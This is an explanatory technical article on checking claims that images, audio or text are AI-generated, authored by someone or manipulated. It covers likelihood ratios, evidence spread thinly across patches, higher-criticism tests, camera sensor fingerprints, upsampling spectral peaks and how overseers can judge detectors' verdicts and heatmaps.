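# Checking claims about style, authorship and AI generation when the evidence is spread across the whole file

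## What is claimed, and what it would mean to check it

Multimedia forensics is the study of where an image, video or recording came from and whether anyone has altered it. Related research on text covers who wrote a passage, or whether a language model did. Some claims in these fields are easy to check and others are very hard, and both kinds can be made about the same photograph. Suppose the caption on a photograph of a street corner states that the sign reads STOP. Anyone who can read can check that from a crop of the sign alone. Suppose the caption also states that an AI system generated the photograph. The same crop might settle that claim if the lettering is garbled, but the sign might equally look normal, which would leave the question open.

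The second outcome has become more common. Early generators (models that produce images, sound or text) often left odd colours or impossible geometry, but newer ones can produce pictures with no visible flaw, as Boato, Montibeller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Don't Guess, Escalate*. Such pictures still contain faint statistical regularities. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes these as low-level traces that come from the generation process and are unrelated to what the picture shows.

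An artifact is any trace, visible or not, that generation or editing leaves behind. Melted lettering is local evidence because a person can judge it from the one region that contains it. A whole-signal claim rests on a statistic computed over most of the file.

Forensic scientists draw a related distinction between reporting and interpreting. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, treats "I found none of the material" as a statement of fact and "None of the material was present" as a statement that may go beyond fact. By the same reasoning, an examiner who writes that she found no sign of generation is reporting what happened in her examination. If she writes that the photograph is authentic, she is making a further claim, which could be wrong even if her examination was faultless.

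### Four kinds of claim

This section covers four kinds of claims. Checking each one requires distinguishing it from a competing explanation of the same file.

| Claim | What it asserts | What might be true instead |
|---|---|---|
| Artistic style | The work has the manner of a certain painter, composer, writer or school | It belongs to a neighbouring style, or shares only the subject matter |
| Authorship | A particular person made it | Someone else did, perhaps an imitator |
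| AI generation | A generator produced it | A person, camera or microphone produced it, and ordinary software then processed it |
| Manipulation | Someone changed part of a genuine file | The file is as the device recorded it, apart from routine resizing and compression |

Some of these claims can be true of a picture while others are false. If an image generator produces a harbour at dawn in the manner of Monet, the claim about style may be true, but the claim that Monet painted it is false. If an editor uses an AI tool to remove a passer-by from a real photograph, the file has been manipulated, but most of its content still comes from a camera. If a detector reports only "fake", the reader can't tell which of these claims the verdict is about.

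Authorship is a source-level question, the Forensic Science Regulator's term for one that compares a trace with its supposed physical or digital source. In its guidance, the Regulator asks experts to allow for variation both between sources and within each one. A writer's letters differ from her novels, so a mismatch between a disputed letter and the novels alone is weak evidence about who wrote the letter. The same question arises for AI-generated images. Boato and colleagues describe patterns specific to a generator's architecture, which analysts can use to attribute an image to the model that made it.

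Manipulation is the most likely of the four to leave local evidence. Camera models differ in their demosaicing, the step that fills in the colour values a sensor did not record, so a picture assembled from two cameras' photos can show one pattern inside the pasted area and another outside it. Even then, the two areas have to be compared, because the pasted area might look entirely normal on its own.

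Mistakes in either direction can do harm. A forged exhibit may pass as genuine. A person confronted with a true recording may also call it AI-generated, which creates doubt or forces the other side to prove it authentic. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this the "liar's dividend", and *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) discusses it in relation to criminal evidence. A detector that wrongly flags authentic files would lend support to such false claims. The same paper notes that accuracy scores often weight every kind of error equally, though the harm from each may be very different.

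### Three overseers

The detector is the system that gives a verdict, and the overseer is the person or model that must accept or reject it. How much the overseer can check alone depends on what she receives, and most cases fall into one of three situations.

In the easiest case, the checker can perceive the evidence herself, as when she reads a sign or counts six fingers on a hand. Fewer claims about AI generation are this easy to check than people tend to assume. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted deliberately difficult portraits into real and generated, and averaged 54% where guessing gives about 50%. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people did better on everyday scenes, at 69% overall, but on a set of special scenes they mistook most of the generated images for real ones, recognising only 40%. *Can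 You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large cross-country study whose participants often performed at or below chance on images, audio and text.

Practice somewhat extends what people can detect. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with US government analysts, whose judgments improved after a 30-minute session on patterns in seven real and 50 generated images. Such training teaches people to notice visible flaws, but it can do little to help them detect artifacts too faint to see or hear.

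An overseer can have the file and still be unable to perceive the trace. Boato and colleagues list unusual peaks in the power spectrum of an image's noise residual among the telltale signs. To find them, an analyst filters out the scene so that mostly fine noise remains, then measures how strongly that noise repeats at each spatial frequency. A peak means that a faint pattern recurs at a regular spacing. Nobody can see this pattern by looking at the photograph, at any magnification. The equivalent in synthetic speech is the fingerprints of the vocoder, the component that turns a description of speech into a waveform.

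The last overseer has no access to the file. This overseer may be a person on the telephone or a text-only language model reading a detector's report.

These last two overseers are in more similar positions than they appear to be. The one with the file can study it for an hour, but if the trace is imperceptible, she will notice no difference between a right verdict and a wrong one. Everything that could change her mind comes from the detector's report, which the overseer without the file also has. But having the file lets her run tests. She can put it through a second detector, or alter part of it and run the first one again, while the other overseer has to ask someone to do this and trust the answer.

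A version of this problem arises when researchers audit AI overseers. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) studied multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, as judges of other models' reasoning. They take a written answer with one false statement about an image and edit the image to make the statement true. A judge that uses the image should then change its verdict. But a judge that takes in the image and misses the edit will keep its verdict, so it gets the same low score as a judge that ignores the image.

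A further test can separate them by measuring whether the judge, shown the original image, prefers the correct answer to the one with the planted error. One model, Llama-3.2-Vision, did so every time on a set of only 22 science questions, yet scored zero on the editing probe. The images in that audit were charts and other ordinary material, not forensic evidence, but an overseer of either kind could take a similar test by sorting authentic and generated files of known origin. If she does no better than chance, having the file in front of her adds nothing to her judgment.

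An overseer who can't see the file can sometimes still judge claims about it. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had pairs of vision-language models debate an image before a text-only judge, which received only the question, the debaters' descriptions and their arguments. On questions where the models disagreed, each model alone was right between 30.7% and 55.0% of the time, while the judge was right between 58.6% and 60.5% of the time. The questions covered diagrams, objects and exam problems, where much of what matters can be put into words and one description can expose a mistake in another. But if a debater reports a peak in a noise spectrum, the judge has to take the number on trust.

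### Faithful, plausible, sufficient

Many detectors supply a heatmap or a cited region along with the verdict. A heatmap is an overlay that purports to show how much each part of the file contributed to the verdict. *AI-Generated Images* (Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid with one value per pixel, higher where the pixel mattered more to the detector's prediction. A cited region is a box, mask, crop or time span offered as the reason for the verdict. Software can derive one from a heatmap by keeping only the brightest part, or a multimodal language model can write out a box's coordinates and a sentence about what is wrong inside it.

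Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input were more relevant to the model's decision. On that reading, a red patch over the sky in a photograph is a claim about the detector, not about whether anything is wrong with the sky. People who look at such overlays easily confuse these two questions with each other and with whether the overlay looks convincing.

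An explanation is faithful if it shows what the detector actually used. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, whose conclusions can differ from one task or model to the next. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. An explanation is plausible if it looks convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion should play no part in testing faithfulness, since a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

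They show how different the two can be with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

Then there is sufficiency: whether what the explanation shows is enough to accept the verdict. Adhikari and Lapata ask their blind judge to apply this standard to arguments, whose premises must provide enough evidence for accepting or rejecting the claim. (Research on explanations also uses "sufficiency" for something else, namely how far the highlighted parts alone sway the model. That is a fact about the model, and a detector can be swayed by a very bad reason.)

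An explanation can be accurate and still not be enough to show that an image is AI-generated. *Defake-o3* (Deng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a box around a cheek with the note "smooth skin". Three annotators reviewed each such box in the paper's training data, asking whether the text matched what was in the box and whether the flaw was more specific to AI generation than a generic attribute that real photographs might share. The skin may really be smooth, and many viewers would find the note plausible, but heavily retouched portraits of real people have smooth skin too.

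Faithfulness and sufficiency also do not always go together, and which one matters depends on what the overseer needs to know. Suppose a detector reached its verdict from pixel noise, but the accompanying text cites a hand with six fingers. The text is unfaithful as an account of the detector. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, built a model with roughly this split, which could mark visible flaws that were not necessarily the main clues for its verdict. The six fingers are still good evidence about this picture, and an overseer who only has to decide about it can use them. If she must decide whether to rely on the detector for the next thousand pictures, most of them without deformed hands, she needs to know what it really used.

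### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Sufficiency comes in degrees, and forensic scientists measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio. It states how many times more probable the observed evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{generated})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{authentic})}$$

A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis in the numerator, according to the reporting rules for DNA laboratories from SWGDAM (2025), the US working group on DNA analysis methods. A ratio below 1 supports the hypothesis in the denominator, and a ratio of exactly 1 favors neither.

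A hypothetical detector flags 90 of every 100 generated photographs and 3 of every 100 authentic ones, so its false-positive rate, the share of authentic items it wrongly flags, is 3%. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.03 = 30. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.10/0.97, or about 0.1, which favours authenticity by roughly ten to one.

The probability that a flagged photograph is generated depends on both the detector's likelihood ratio and how common generated photographs were to begin with. Suppose the ratio is 30 and 100 of 10,000 photographs are generated. The detector flags 90 of those 100 and also 297 of the 9,900 authentic ones, so only 23% of the flagged photographs are generated. If half of the 10,000 are generated, the share rises to 97% with the same detector. In general, the odds before seeing the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, give the odds afterwards.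 The Forensic Science Regulator warns experts against the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy, which here would be to take a ratio of 30 to mean that the photograph is 30 times more likely to be generated than authentic.

The same arithmetic shows why the smooth skin was weak evidence. If it appears in 60 of 100 generated portraits and 50 of 100 authentic ones (again invented figures), its ratio is 1.2, and drawing a box around it barely changes the odds. A deformity that appears in 20 of 100 generated portraits and 1 in 1,000 authentic ones has a ratio of 200. Neither ratio can be worked out from the crop alone, because each depends on how often the feature appears in other pictures. Weak traces can still matter, since many small ratios can combine into a large one.

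An overseer first needs to find out how the evidence is spread through the file, because this decides whether any region could settle the claim. Next she needs to know what the detector measured, over how much of the file, and how it combined the measurements into one score. She needs to know this before she can test the explanation, because a heatmap is a claim about how the detector computed its verdict. Last, she needs to test the verdict separately, by checking the detector against files whose origin is known. The detector may be right about the photograph even if its heatmap is misleading, and an accurate heatmap may show that the detector relied on a bad reason.

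## How to tell whether the evidence is local or spread out

Detectors often divide an image into patches, small squares that they score separately. In a recording, a patch is a short slice of sound. One patch may be enough if the evidence is local, as with the garbled sign. Evidence spread over the whole file can be redundant or thin, and the two need different checks. Redundant evidence is strong enough in almost any part of the file to support the verdict, while thin evidence is so weak in each part that it supports the verdict only when added up over many parts. A detector can be equally accurate with either kind, but a crop is useful to the overseer only if the evidence is redundant.

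### Adding up ten thousand weak traces

This example of thin evidence uses invented numbers. An image has $n = 10{,}000$ patches, and a detector gives patch $i$ a score $x_i$. In an authentic image, the scores follow $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a generated image, they follow $N(0.05, 1)$, so each patch scores on average a twentieth of a standard deviation higher. Within either kind of image, the scores are independent, so one patch's score gives no information about another's.

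The likelihood ratio for one score $x$ is the height of the second bell curve at $x$ divided by the height of the first. Its natural logarithm, written $\ell(x)$, is

$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{e^{-(x-0.05)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = 0.05x - 0.00125.$$

A positive value favours "generated" and a negative one favours "authentic". Likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add. The total for the image, $L$, is

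$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i) = 0.05\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - 12.5.$$

The scores sum to about 0 in an authentic image, so $L$ averages −12.5, and to about 500 in a generated image, so $L$ averages +12.5. The standard deviation of $L$ is $0.05 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 5$ in both cases, so the two averages are 25 apart, or 5 standard deviations. A detector that labels an image "generated" whenever $L$ is above 0 is wrong only when $L$ is at least 2.5 standard deviations from its average in the wrong direction, which happens about 0.6% of the time.

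The same detector would be right about 51% of the time from a single patch. In a typical generated image, around 5,100 patches score as "generated" and 4,900 as "authentic", and in an authentic image the numbers are reversed. A heatmap of these scores would look like random speckle either way. Even the highest score in an authentic image, usually near 3.9, has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, the same as the smooth skin in the earlier example.

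No single patch is necessary either. If someone deletes a random tenth of the patches, the remaining 9,000 still separate the two kinds of image by 4.7 standard deviations, and the error rate rises only to about 0.9%.

Text detectors also work better with more text. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) scored essays by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a passage. Perplexity separated whole ChatGPT essays from human ones very well but did worse on single sentences, and the two were generally hard to tell apart below a text length of 100. Watermark detectors also add up many small statistical traces, though someone planted those traces on purpose.

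### Why the highest-scoring patches prove nothing

Someone defending a verdict of "generated" might show the overseer the ten patches with the highest scores. In an authentic image from the example, the ten highest of 10,000 scores add up to about 33.7 by chance. Their summed log-likelihood ratio is $0.05 \times 33.7 - 10 \times 0.00125$, or about 1.67. In a generated image, each of the ten scores is about 0.05 higher, and the summed log-likelihood ratio is about 1.70.

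A log-likelihood ratio of 1.67 or 1.70 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of a little over 5, so the ten patches appear to favour "generated" by about five to one whichever kind of image they came from. The difference of 0.025 between the two sums is too small to tell the two kinds of image apart, since the sum varies by roughly 0.07 among images of the same kind. The ten lowest patches of the generated image sum to about −1.67, so showing those instead would appear to support the opposite verdict.

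The arithmetic goes wrong because the formula for $\ell(x)$ describes a patch chosen without regard to its score. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) retells a story by the statistician John Tukey about this kind of mistake. A young scientist is excited that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, and a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce an average of 12.5.

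A fair test compares the ten selected patches with the ten highest-scoring patches that the same detector selects in the same way from authentic images. A score of 10 would still be overwhelming evidence after a search through 10,000 patches, because chance would almost never produce a score above 6 anywhere in an authentic image. A badly deformed hand can also be convincing if authentic photographs hardly ever contain anything like it.

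### What happens when patches are not independent

The 0.6% error also depends on the patches being independent. Patches from one photograph share a lens, a sensor and a compression setting, any of which could push all their scores slightly up or down together. If every pair of patches has the same correlation $\rho$, the $n$ patches carry only as much information about the average score as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective sample size:

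$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.001, a correlation far too small to notice in any two patches. The 10,000 patches then provide only as much evidence as about 909 independent ones. The separation between authentic and generated images falls from 5 standard deviations to 1.5, and the error rises from 0.6% to about 23%.

This correlation can be pictured as an offset shared by all the patches in an image. The offset varies from image to image with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 0.03, which is similar in size to the trace the detector is meant to pick up, a shift of 0.05. Averaging over more patches removes the noise specific to each patch but leaves the offset unchanged. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which studies repeated sampling from AI models, shows that the effective sample size cannot exceed $1/\rho$ and reaches half of that limit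 by about $n = 1/\rho$. In the example the limit is 1,000, so the error would be about 21% even with infinitely many patches.

Wrongly assuming that the scores are independent does more harm when the detector reports a likelihood ratio instead of only a verdict. Under that assumption, a total of $L = 12.5$ gives a ratio of about 270,000 in favour of "generated". Accounting for the correlation reduces the ratio to about 3. About one authentic image in fifteen would reach a total that high.

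*Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) notes that when pairs have different correlations, the average over all pairs can be used as $\rho$ if the measurements have equal variances. The paper applies the formula to errors made by groups of four models that outline structures in medical images. At one of the error thresholds it tested, a group of four was equivalent to between about 1.6 and 2.9 independent models on average, depending on the task.

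The effective sample size can also depend on the question. In one text collection studied in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), about 1,000 rows drawn as whole documents were as informative as 217 independent rows for checking a cutoff at the median, and as 621 for checking one at the 95th percentile. An overseer therefore can't reduce the sample size by the same factor for every patch-based score.

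She can avoid the problem by finding out how often the detector wrongly flags complete authentic files, because those files contain whatever correlation real files have. That error rate is much more trustworthy than one obtained by multiplying patch ratios together. Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) give similar advice for text in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*. They test sentences separately but recommend setting the final threshold on complete documents of known origin, because neighbouring sentences depend on each other.

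### A few altered patches among many

In the examples so far, every patch carried a trace. In other cases only a few patches do, and nobody knows which ones. An editor might have retouched small areas all over a photograph, or rewritten a handful of sentences in a machine-written article. Similarly, Kipnis (2019), in *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Authorship Attribution*, says that relatively few words out of possibly thousands distinguish two writers, and that no single word is decisive.

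Statisticians call this the rare-and-weak model. Yuri Ingster worked out its limits, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, found a practical test that reaches them. The scores in an untouched file follow $N(0,1)$ as before. In an altered file, each score follows

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1) + \varepsilon\,N(\mu,1),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of altered patches and $\mu$ is the strength of the trace in each, in standard deviations. To compare files of different sizes, the theory rewrites both quantities in terms of $n$:

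$$\varepsilon = n^{-\beta}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2r\log n}.$$

Altered patches are rarer when $\beta$ is larger, and each is more conspicuous when $r$ is larger. The highest of $n$ scores in an untouched file is close to $\sqrt{2\log n}$ when $n$ is large, so if $r$ is below 1, a typical altered patch scores lower than the highest-scoring untouched ones.

Two boundaries divide the possible cases. The detection boundary gives the smallest $r$ at which any test can tell that the file contains altered patches at all:

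$$r_{\text{detect}}(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}, & \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4} \\ \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

The identification boundary for telling which patches were altered is $r = \beta$. Klaus and Strimmer (2011), in *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, also write it as $\mu = \sqrt{-2\log\varepsilon}$. Below this boundary, according to the theory set out in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014), even the best possible labelling makes about as many mistakes as there are altered patches, so an analyst could do about as well by marking no patches as altered.

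Between the two boundaries, a detector can correctly detect that someone altered the file but be unable to show where. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2014) make practical use of this region in *Detection Boundary and Higher Criticism Approach for Rare and Weak Genetic Effects*, where they look for stretches of the genome that influence a trait even when the effects of individual variants are too weak to separate from noise.

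For example, if $n = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.6$, about 40 patches are altered. The detection boundary is at $r = 0.1$, or a strength of about 1.36 standard deviations. The identification boundary is at $r = 0.6$, or about 3.32 standard deviations. Finding every altered patch without error requires about 7 standard deviations, by the formula in Jin and Ke.

At a strength of 2.5, the file lies between the first two boundaries. An untouched file has about 7 patches that score above 3.2, and the altered file has about 17. If altered and untouched files are equally common, an analyst who calls a file altered when it has 12 or more such patches will be wrong less than 10% of the time. If she then draws boxes around the 17 high-scoring patches, about 7 of the boxes will be around untouched patches, and about 30 of the 40 altered patches will have no box.

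At the detection boundary, boxes would be almost useless, because only about 4 of the 40 highest-scoring patches would be altered. By a formula in Klaus and Strimmer, a patch would need a score of about 4.75 to be more likely altered than not, and only about one altered patch in 3,000 scores that high. At the identification boundary, the required score drops to 3.32, which half of the altered patches exceed.

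The simple sum from the first example works badly here. Forty patches shifted by 2.5 add 100 to the total score, but the total already varies by 100 from file to file, so a detector that used it would be wrong about 31% of the time. Counting high scores works better because it ignores the thousands of patches that contain only noise. The test that Donoho and Jin developed, higher criticism, does this at many cutoffs and keeps the most striking result:

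$$HC = \max_{0<\alpha\le\alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(F_\alpha - \alpha\right)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of untouched patches that would exceed a given cutoff by chance, $F_\alpha$ is the share of all patches that did exceed it, and $\alpha_0$ limits the search to fairly high cutoffs. You can run the test without knowing $\varepsilon$ or $\mu$ in advance.

Kashtan and Kipnis tried higher criticism on 18 biographies written by ChatGPT, before and after a human edited some of the sentences. Using perplexities from a small language model, Phi2, the test was significant at the 5% level for 12 of the edited versions and 3 of the unedited ones. The most extreme sentence in each article was never significant by itself after correction for the number of sentences tested, although Kashtan and Kipnis attribute this mainly to the small sample used for calibration. When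 the test flags an article, it also lists suspect sentences, but they stress that these are selected by a calculation over the whole article and need not be significant individually.

Both boundaries become exact only as $n$ grows without limit. With 10,000 patches and a strength of 1.36, about 38 patches in an altered file would score above 2.7, compared with 35 in an untouched one. Chance alone moves that count by about 6, so detection would be unreliable in practice. Donoho and Jin give a more extreme case, well inside the detectable region, where the expected signal is still below the approximate critical value even with ten billion observations. A strength of 1.36 is therefore a rough guide to where detection starts to become possible, and an analyst who claims to detect traces near that strength should have test results to support the claim.

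### Sorting a case into local, redundant or thin

An overseer can find out whether the evidence is local or spread out by running the detector on parts of files, or by asking someone else to do so. She needs a set of authentic and generated files of known origin that resemble the disputed file in subject, resolution and compression. The disputed file alone is not enough, because the scores for its parts may look much the same whether it is generated or authentic.

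She first has the detector score single random patches, then random subsets of increasing size. Last, she removes parts of each file and has the detector score what is left. At each step she records how often it is wrong. The table shows the expected error rates in three invented cases, each with 10,000 independent patches and equal numbers of authentic and generated files. In the local case, the altered patch is in a different place in each generated file.

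| Patches scored, chosen at random | Local: one patch shifted by 10 | Redundant: every patch shifted by 3 | Thin: every patch shifted by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% | 49% |
| 100 | 50% | below 0.1% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 45% | below 0.1% | 21% |
| 5,000 | 25% | below 0.1% | 4% |
| 9,000 | 5% | below 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 0.6% |

Redundant evidence is the easiest to recognise, because single patches give good accuracy. The overseer can then check the verdict on a few patches she picks herself, which avoids the selection problem.

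Removing parts of a file can show whether the evidence is local or spread thinly across it. Testing random subsets doesn't separate the two cases, because in both of them single patches are almost useless and the error falls only as the subsets grow. If the evidence is local, removing the one patch that contains it reduces the detector to guessing, while that patch alone is enough for a correct verdict. If the evidence is spread thinly, the detector loses about the same accuracy whichever tenth of the file is missing. A check of a cited region should therefore compare it with random regions of the same size, both when it is removed and when it is all that remains.

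A few altered patches scattered through the file would also look spread out on this test, since no single region matters much. Unlike a uniform trace, they are easier to detect by counting high scores than by summing the scores.

Testing larger and larger subsets of patches can also reveal correlation. In the independent thin case, going from 5,000 patches to 10,000 cuts the error from 4% to 0.6%. With a correlation of 0.001 between all pairs, the same increase cuts the error only from 24% to 23%. An error curve that levels off well above zero suggests that the patches share some source of variation and that adding more will not help. Small test sets make these differences harder to see, since a measured error of 21% on 200 files has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

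The results depend on the detector as well as the files, and a detector may ignore evidence that is there. In *All Patches Matter, More Patches Better*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took one random patch from an image and repeated it to fill the whole frame. Detectors still reached 90% accuracy on images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, which suggests that most patches contain enough evidence on their own. Yet hiding a single patch of a complete image lowered accuracy by 18.7% on average, as one would expect if the evidence were local. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to training. Once a detector can classify the training examples correctly from a few patches with easy artifacts, further training does little to make it use the others. An overseer who only removed patches would have concluded that the evidence was in one place, when nearly every part of the image contained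 it.

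## How detectors of AI-generated images and sound reach a verdict

Whether the evidence in a file is local, redundant or thin depends partly on what the detector measures. Some detectors look for the noise of a camera sensor, which a generated picture should lack. Others look for regular patterns that a generator's calculations leave in its output. Many learn from labelled examples, so their builders did not choose the trace in advance.

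### Camera sensor noise

The pixels of a camera sensor do not all respond equally to light. Small manufacturing differences make some slightly more sensitive than others, and the pattern differs even between two cameras of the same model. Forensic examiners use it as a fingerprint to test whether a particular camera took a photograph. For each pixel, the usual model is

$$I = I_0(1 + K) + \Theta,$$

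where $I$ is the recorded brightness, $I_0$ is the brightness a perfect sensor would have recorded, $K$ is the pixel's deviation in sensitivity and $\Theta$ is all other noise. Because the fingerprint multiplies the light, it disappears in black areas. Overexposed areas lose it too, since every pixel there records the maximum.

Other noise hides $K$ in any single photograph, so the examiner collects $N$ photographs from the camera, preferably of bright, plain scenes. She smooths each one with a denoising filter and subtracts the result from the original. This leaves a residual $W_i$, which is roughly $I_iK$ plus noise. The least-squares estimate of the fingerprint at each pixel is

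$$\hat{K} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i I_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i^2}.$$

The noise changes from one photograph to the next and largely averages out, while $K$ stays the same.

To test a disputed photograph, she extracts its residual $W$ in the same way. Over all $n$ pixels, she then computes the correlation between $W$ and $I\hat{K}$, the residual expected from the fingerprint. If a different camera took the picture, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

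The test needs many pixels, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every pixel has a brightness of 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, $K$ has a standard deviation of 0.2%, and the other noise has a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels. The fingerprint then shifts a typical pixel by about a quarter of a level. With 50 reference photographs, the expected correlation is about 0.044. That is only 2.8 standard deviations above zero in a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, but 11 in a patch of 256 × 256 and 44 in a full megapixel. With only one reference photograph, a full megapixel gives only about 7 standard deviations.

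A 12-megapixel photograph contains about 180 patches of 256 × 256 pixels, and in this example almost any one of them would be enough to identify the camera. A few hundred pixels would be too few to support a conclusion either way, so an examiner who runs the test window by window to find a pasted area needs large windows.

A strong match between a picture and a camera's fingerprint is good evidence that a camera took the picture, although anyone with enough photographs from a camera can estimate its fingerprint and multiply it into a generated image. A missing match is much weaker evidence that a generator made the picture, because the examiner may have the wrong camera, or someone may have cropped or resized the file so that its pixels no longer line up with the fingerprint.

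### Regular peaks from upsampling

Many generators first produce a small version of a picture or recording and then enlarge it in several steps. Each of these steps, called upsampling, can leave a faint pattern that repeats at a fixed spacing.

Take a signal $x$ with $N$ samples. To double its sampling rate, the generator puts a zero after every sample and then applies a short filter that fills in the gaps. (Transposed convolution, also called deconvolution, does both at once with filter weights learned in training.) Before filtering, the stretched signal $y$ has $y[2n] = x[n]$ and zeros everywhere else. Its discrete Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each frequency $k$, is

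$$Y(k) = \sum_{m=0}^{2N-1} y[m]\,e^{-2\pi i k m/2N} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\,e^{-2\pi i k n/N} = X(k), \qquad k = 0,\dots,2N-1.$$

Since $X$ repeats every $N$ steps, $Y$ contains the original spectrum twice. An ideal filter would remove the second copy, but a short learned filter usually leaves some of it. The leftover is easiest to see where it copies the strongest part of the original spectrum, which in a picture is usually frequency zero, the average brightness. That copy appears at $k = N$, the highest frequency the new signal can contain.

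For example, doubling the length of a constant signal 10, 10, 10 by inserting a zero after each sample gives 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0. A filter that fills each gap with half of each neighbour restores 10 everywhere. If training leaves the two weights at 0.5 and 0.45, each gap gets 9.5 instead, and the output ripples between 10 and 9.5. A second doubling stretches this ripple to repeat every four samples and may add another. After three doublings, the spectrum can have peaks at every multiple of one eighth of the final sampling rate. In an image, this happens along both rows and columns, producing a grid of peaks in the two-dimensional spectrum.

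The ripple runs through the whole signal, but it may be tiny. If its amplitude is 0.25 and everything else behaves like independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, the peak from $n$ samples is $0.05\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations high. At CD quality, with 44,100 samples per second, the peak is about 1 standard deviation high for a hundredth of a second of sound and about 10 for a full second. Very short slices therefore contain little evidence, while longer ones contain more than enough, and an accurate heatmap over time would be almost flat.

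It is less clear how strong the peaks are in current pictures. *A Single Simple Patch is All You Need for AI-generated Image Detection* (Chen, Yao and Niu, 2024) cites earlier work that found no obvious frequency artifacts in images from diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) cites other work that found them in a weaker form.

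An overlay on the picture is a poor way to show evidence that is spread across the whole file. In *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection*, Kirui, Hyuk and colleagues (2026) built a detector for faces with two branches, one that analyzes the picture and one that analyzes its Fourier spectrum. They explain its verdicts with heatmaps that are brightest around the eyes, nose and mouth. But every value in the spectrum depends on every pixel of the face, so a bright spot over the mouth cannot show where a spectral peak is. The heatmaps may still describe the picture branch, which could probably have reached most of the verdicts alone. On the main dataset, a similar network without the spectrum scored 99.42%, against 99.61% for the full detector.

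### Music and speech

Spectral peaks have been especially useful for detecting generated music. In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), Darius Afchar and colleagues proved mathematically that deconvolution leaves systematic peaks in a generator's output. Their positions depend only on the generator's design. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues recount in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) that when Afchar's group trained the same design on different music collections or from different random starting points, the peaks appeared in the same places.

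Afchar's detector first averages the spectrum of a recording over time, which makes the peaks stand out because they stay at the same frequencies while notes come and go. It then subtracts a baseline to isolate the narrow peaks, keeps the band from 5 to 16 kHz, and feeds the result to a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. In the group's experiments it was more than 99% accurate. An overseer can check such a verdict without a heatmap by asking for the frequencies of the peaks, looking for them in an ordinary spectrum plot of the recording, and seeing whether authentic recordings have peaks there too.

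*MUSEBENCH* (2026), a study of detectors and artifacts in AI-generated music, reports that the peaks are far more distinct after a second Fourier transform, applied to the spectrum. Because the peaks are evenly spaced along the frequency axis, the second transform gathers many small ones into a few large values. *MUSEBENCH* also describes local evidence that a listener can judge from a short clip, such as sung syllables that aren't words or passages that no performer could physically play.

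The peaks are easy to move. Speeding up a track by 25% moves a peak at 8 kHz to 10 kHz, and a detector that expects it at 8 kHz will miss it. Dugelay and colleagues cite an earlier neural-network detector whose accuracy fell to between 1% and 3% after a pitch change. They also cite tests in which resampling alone reversed the verdict on a large fraction of generated tracks.

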